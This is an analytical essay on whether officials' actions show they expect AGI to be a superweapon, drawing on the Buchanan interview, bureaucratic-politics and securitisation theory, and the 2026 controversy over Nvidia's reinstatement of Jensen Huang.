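We can infer officials' beliefs from their conduct only if officials who expected a superweapon would act on that belief. Some people who expect AGI soon assume they would, and conclude that no government believes them because laboratories operate so freely. If a company announced that it was building a private nuclear arsenal, the police would intervene within days. Several companies say they are building AGI, which might be able to break into weapons systems or sabotage rival projects, yet officials mostly treat them like other successful technology firms.

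The simplest explanation is that officials treat such announcements as marketing. SpaceX talks of colonising Mars and fusion companies promise abundant cheap power, but no finance ministry plans its budget around either. Officials may also expect AGI to arrive so gradually that no company gains a decisive lead. Or they may believe in the danger and respond badly. Few officials doubt that another pandemic will come, yet even after Covid-19, governments do little to improve ventilation or prepare vaccines in advance.

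Marketing is a weaker explanation than it once was, at least in Washington, because the administration took Fable 5 seriously enough to order it off the market in June 2026.

### An adviser who expected it

Ben Buchanan was a senior adviser on AI in President Biden's White House. In March 2025 *The New York Times* published Ezra Klein's interview with him under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that Buchanan thinks transformative AI is likely before the end of the decade and has been trying to persuade policymakers and journalists to take the possibility more seriously.

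The administration he advised restricted chip sales to China. In 2023 it also used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* It did not take over a laboratory or try to make AI research secret. So at least one well-placed official expected something like AGI within about five years, but his government did only a small part of what one might expect if it were preparing for a superweapon.

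Buchanan's account is still limited evidence. He gave the interview after leaving office, when the forecast carried little risk for him, and an adviser's forecast doesn't show what the president believed. Transformative AI could also change the economy without giving anyone military dominance. Leicht is sure that somebody on Biden's National Security Council worked out how quickly a president could turn a laboratory into a locked-down, half-governmental body. He offers no evidence for this, and officials plan for many things they think unlikely.

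### Why belief may not lead to action

Officials disagree with one another, and seizing an AI laboratory would require many of them to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it required the consent of the White House, the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Treasury and Congress, and that each would consent with probability 0.6 if most people in the government expected a superweapon. If they decided independently, all five would consent with probability 0.6^5, or about 0.08. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that the government expected a superweapon would then lower that estimate only to about 19% after seeing no seizure, even if a government of sceptics would never seize a laboratory. If the other four simply followed the president, the probability of consent would be 0.6 and the estimate would fall to about 9%. The absence of a seizure is therefore stronger evidence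 that the government doesn't expect a superweapon when one person has more power to decide alone.

The state also depends on the companies. *Soft Nationalization* cites more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and considers a government takeover unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. Leicht thinks Washington has to keep the laboratories afloat or lose both its strategic edge and the stock market's gains. The officials who fear China most might leave the laboratories alone for that reason, since a seizure that drove away the best researchers would help China. In the Cairo Review's view, Beijing faces the same problem, although it can compel companies much more easily.

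The NSA seems to have needed Anthropic even after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Cairo Review mentions reports from early June 2026 that the agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

A government that holds back alone, like a laboratory that pauses alone, gives up its lead without removing the danger, and the more decisive it expects AI to be, the worse holding back looks. Tighter control at home could also send customers to Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off. This reasoning explains why someone who believes AI is a superweapon would refuse to pause, but not why they would leave model weights poorly guarded, since better security also slows rivals.

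Officials can also believe in a superweapon years before they have the means to act, as they did between 1939 and 1941. The Cairo Review expects Washington to move in stages, first requiring reporting and testing, then requiring permission for certain releases, and then bringing laboratories into classified work. It would seize them only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. The Review lists four events that could speed this up: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough. But *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing law is probably adequate for taking control of AGI, if officials take its potential seriously. If so, slow institutions are a weaker excuse for inaction, though courts might disagree that the law is adequate.

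| Reason for inaction | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Officials disagree | Compromises, reversals and long delays | An official who acts against his own stated fears |
| The state depends on the companies | No seizure of a laboratory | Few demands for better security in return for support |
| Restraint by one country achieves little | No pause in development | Help for the rival |
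| Institutions are slow | No new law or agency yet | Fast decisions in the opposite direction |

All four explanations fit inaction better than they fit conduct that helps China. The Commerce Department was already refusing licences to sell the H200 there, so officials could have kept the chip out without overcoming a bureaucracy. They had to change the policy to allow sales.

### Action without belief

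In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison used the Cuban Missile Crisis to propose several ways to explain what a government does. One treats the government as a single person choosing the best means to an end. Another, which he called governmental politics and others call *bureaucratic politics*, treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, information and ambitions. In 1962 the American military chiefs pressed for air strikes and an invasion, several of Kennedy's civilian advisers preferred a blockade, and Kennedy chose the blockade. If decisions are made this way, a policy may not exactly match anyone's beliefs. Officials also tend to focus on the part of a problem their own department handles, so a Treasury secretary worries about banks and an intelligence chief about spies.

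*Securitisation* is a theory of how officials obtain unusual powers, set out by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). An official or other influential person presents something as a threat to the survival of, for example, the nation. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The threat may be real and the speaker sincere. Lindsay uses the word more narrowly, for exaggeration by people who profit from it. His example is cyber policy, where talk of catastrophic attacks drew attention from the much more common problem of espionage.

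Agencies can gain from secrecy as well as alarm. Leicht argues that once the facts about a model are classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they have the knowledge and secure buildings to decide what to do about it, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim. The NSA would want this authority whether it expected a superweapon or wanted a larger role in AI policy. Alarm can also excuse inaction. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talking about a race to AGI as though it had its own momentum lets governments neglect the effects of the AI that people already use.

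Such language reveals little about policy. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, two speakers used it but drew opposite conclusions about whom to sell to. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, called winning the AI competition imperative for national security, and then argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, much of which Nvidia would sell. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also spoke of a race that America could not lose, but he wanted China shut out permanently, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

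### Restoring Nvidia's chief executive

Huang was at that hearing because of events in November. He resigned on 12 November after reports of several affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's board said it was not considering his return, then reinstated him unanimously 11 days after he left.

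*The Washington Post* reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Defense Production Act as leverage over the board. The law lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of commercial ones. According to Attack of the Fanboy, which relayed the report, the *Post* cited three people familiar with the debate and named Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, among those involved. Two of the sources also named Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer. The act gives no clear way to install a chief executive, but one administration official said the government could use it to force Nvidia to move production to military projects. That would have reduced the company's profits.

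The Pentagon denied the story. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) quotes an official who told *Newsweek* that the discussions "never happened" and that none of the three men had made such a proposal. The official was anonymous, like the *Post*'s sources. The Pentagon would have had reason to deny the story even if it was true, because threatening a company with a wartime law over its choice of chief executive looks bad. The *Post*'s sources may have made casual talk sound like a plan. Even on the *Post*'s account, it is unclear whether anyone passed the idea on to Nvidia, Trump or Vice President Vance. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors had not felt threatened.

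Trump told CNBC that he had "convinced" the board, and he gave a security reason. Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* reports that he feared a Chinese company might hire Huang and spoke of the "vast amount of knowledge in his brain". The Manhattan Project offers a precedent. In July 1943 Leslie Groves ordered a security clearance for the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, despite his communist associations, because he considered him essential. Someone who expects a superweapon may therefore overlook a security risk to keep an irreplaceable person.

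But the Army kept watching Oppenheimer closely, while Trump offered Nvidia leniency. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he told *The Wall Street Journal* he had assured the board his administration would not punish the company for possible breaches of export controls or securities law if it rehired Huang. The article also cites a *New York Times* report that Trump learned in 2025 of intelligence that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, and chose not to act. A president who thought Nvidia's chips would decide the balance of power would want to enforce the export rules more strictly against Nvidia than against anyone else.

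The stock market explains the leniency better. The scandal wiped out $1.5 trillion of Nvidia's value, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. On the day Huang returned, Nvidia's shares rose 34% and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%. Two of the *Post*'s sources said Trump and Vance had come to believe that only Huang could steady the markets. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Totally involved'* that when CNBC asked Trump whether the fall in share prices had influenced him, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term".

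Trump also had personal reasons. His Nvidia holdings were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, and Huang had donated to his White House ballroom project. The White House says outside managers run the president's investments without his direction. He would have had a strong political reason to stop a market slump even without the shares.

If the *Post* is right, the Pentagon officials may have wanted Huang back for a different reason. Their threat would have worked by cutting Nvidia's profits, so it would make little sense for someone trying to raise its share price unless he was sure he would never have to carry it out. The officials could have cared about the military's supply of chips while Trump cared about the market, as we would expect from Allison's account of bargaining. Even so, the reported discussion is weak evidence that they expected a superweapon. The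 act's main purpose is to put military orders first, and officials who thought Nvidia's chips would decide a war could have used it for that before Huang resigned.

### Telling belief from motive

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's support for the chip rule in the same fortnight is better evidence that he fears Chinese AI than his public remarks are. His department helped write the rule, which the government announced on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned, while AI shares were already falling. A Treasury secretary answers for the markets more than most officials do, so pushing a new restriction on Nvidia at that moment went against his own interests. A week later he helped persuade the board to take Huang back, though he had recently called for a "dramatic shake-up" at the company. He may have been following Trump's wishes, in which case this second act is weak evidence about his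 own beliefs.

The NSA's reported use of Mythos is informative because the agency did not advertise it. It shows that the NSA values the model, but a spy agency would also value a useful tool that was not a superweapon. The agency's handling of the software flaws it finds with Mythos would reveal more. If it regularly passed them to American companies for repair, that would suggest it considers defence at least as important as attack.

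Timing can help distinguish belief from political pressure. Leicht expects Washington to overreach after each incident and then partly retreat. Officials would do this whether they expected a superweapon or only wanted to avoid blame for the next attack. New security requirements introduced with no recent scandal or approaching summit would be harder to explain unless officials believed a superweapon was coming. So would an agency giving up some of its authority, for example if the NSA let civilian experts check its classified thresholds because it cared more about getting them right than about controlling them.

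Internal records may provide the best evidence. Scott has told Nvidia to preserve its documents, and his committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senators could also ask for the Commerce Department's messages about Megaspeed. If officials wrote in 2025 that the missing chips could help China build a decisive weapon, and then let the sales continue, belief alone was clearly not enough to make them act. If they wrote only about fines and bad publicity, they probably did not believe this.
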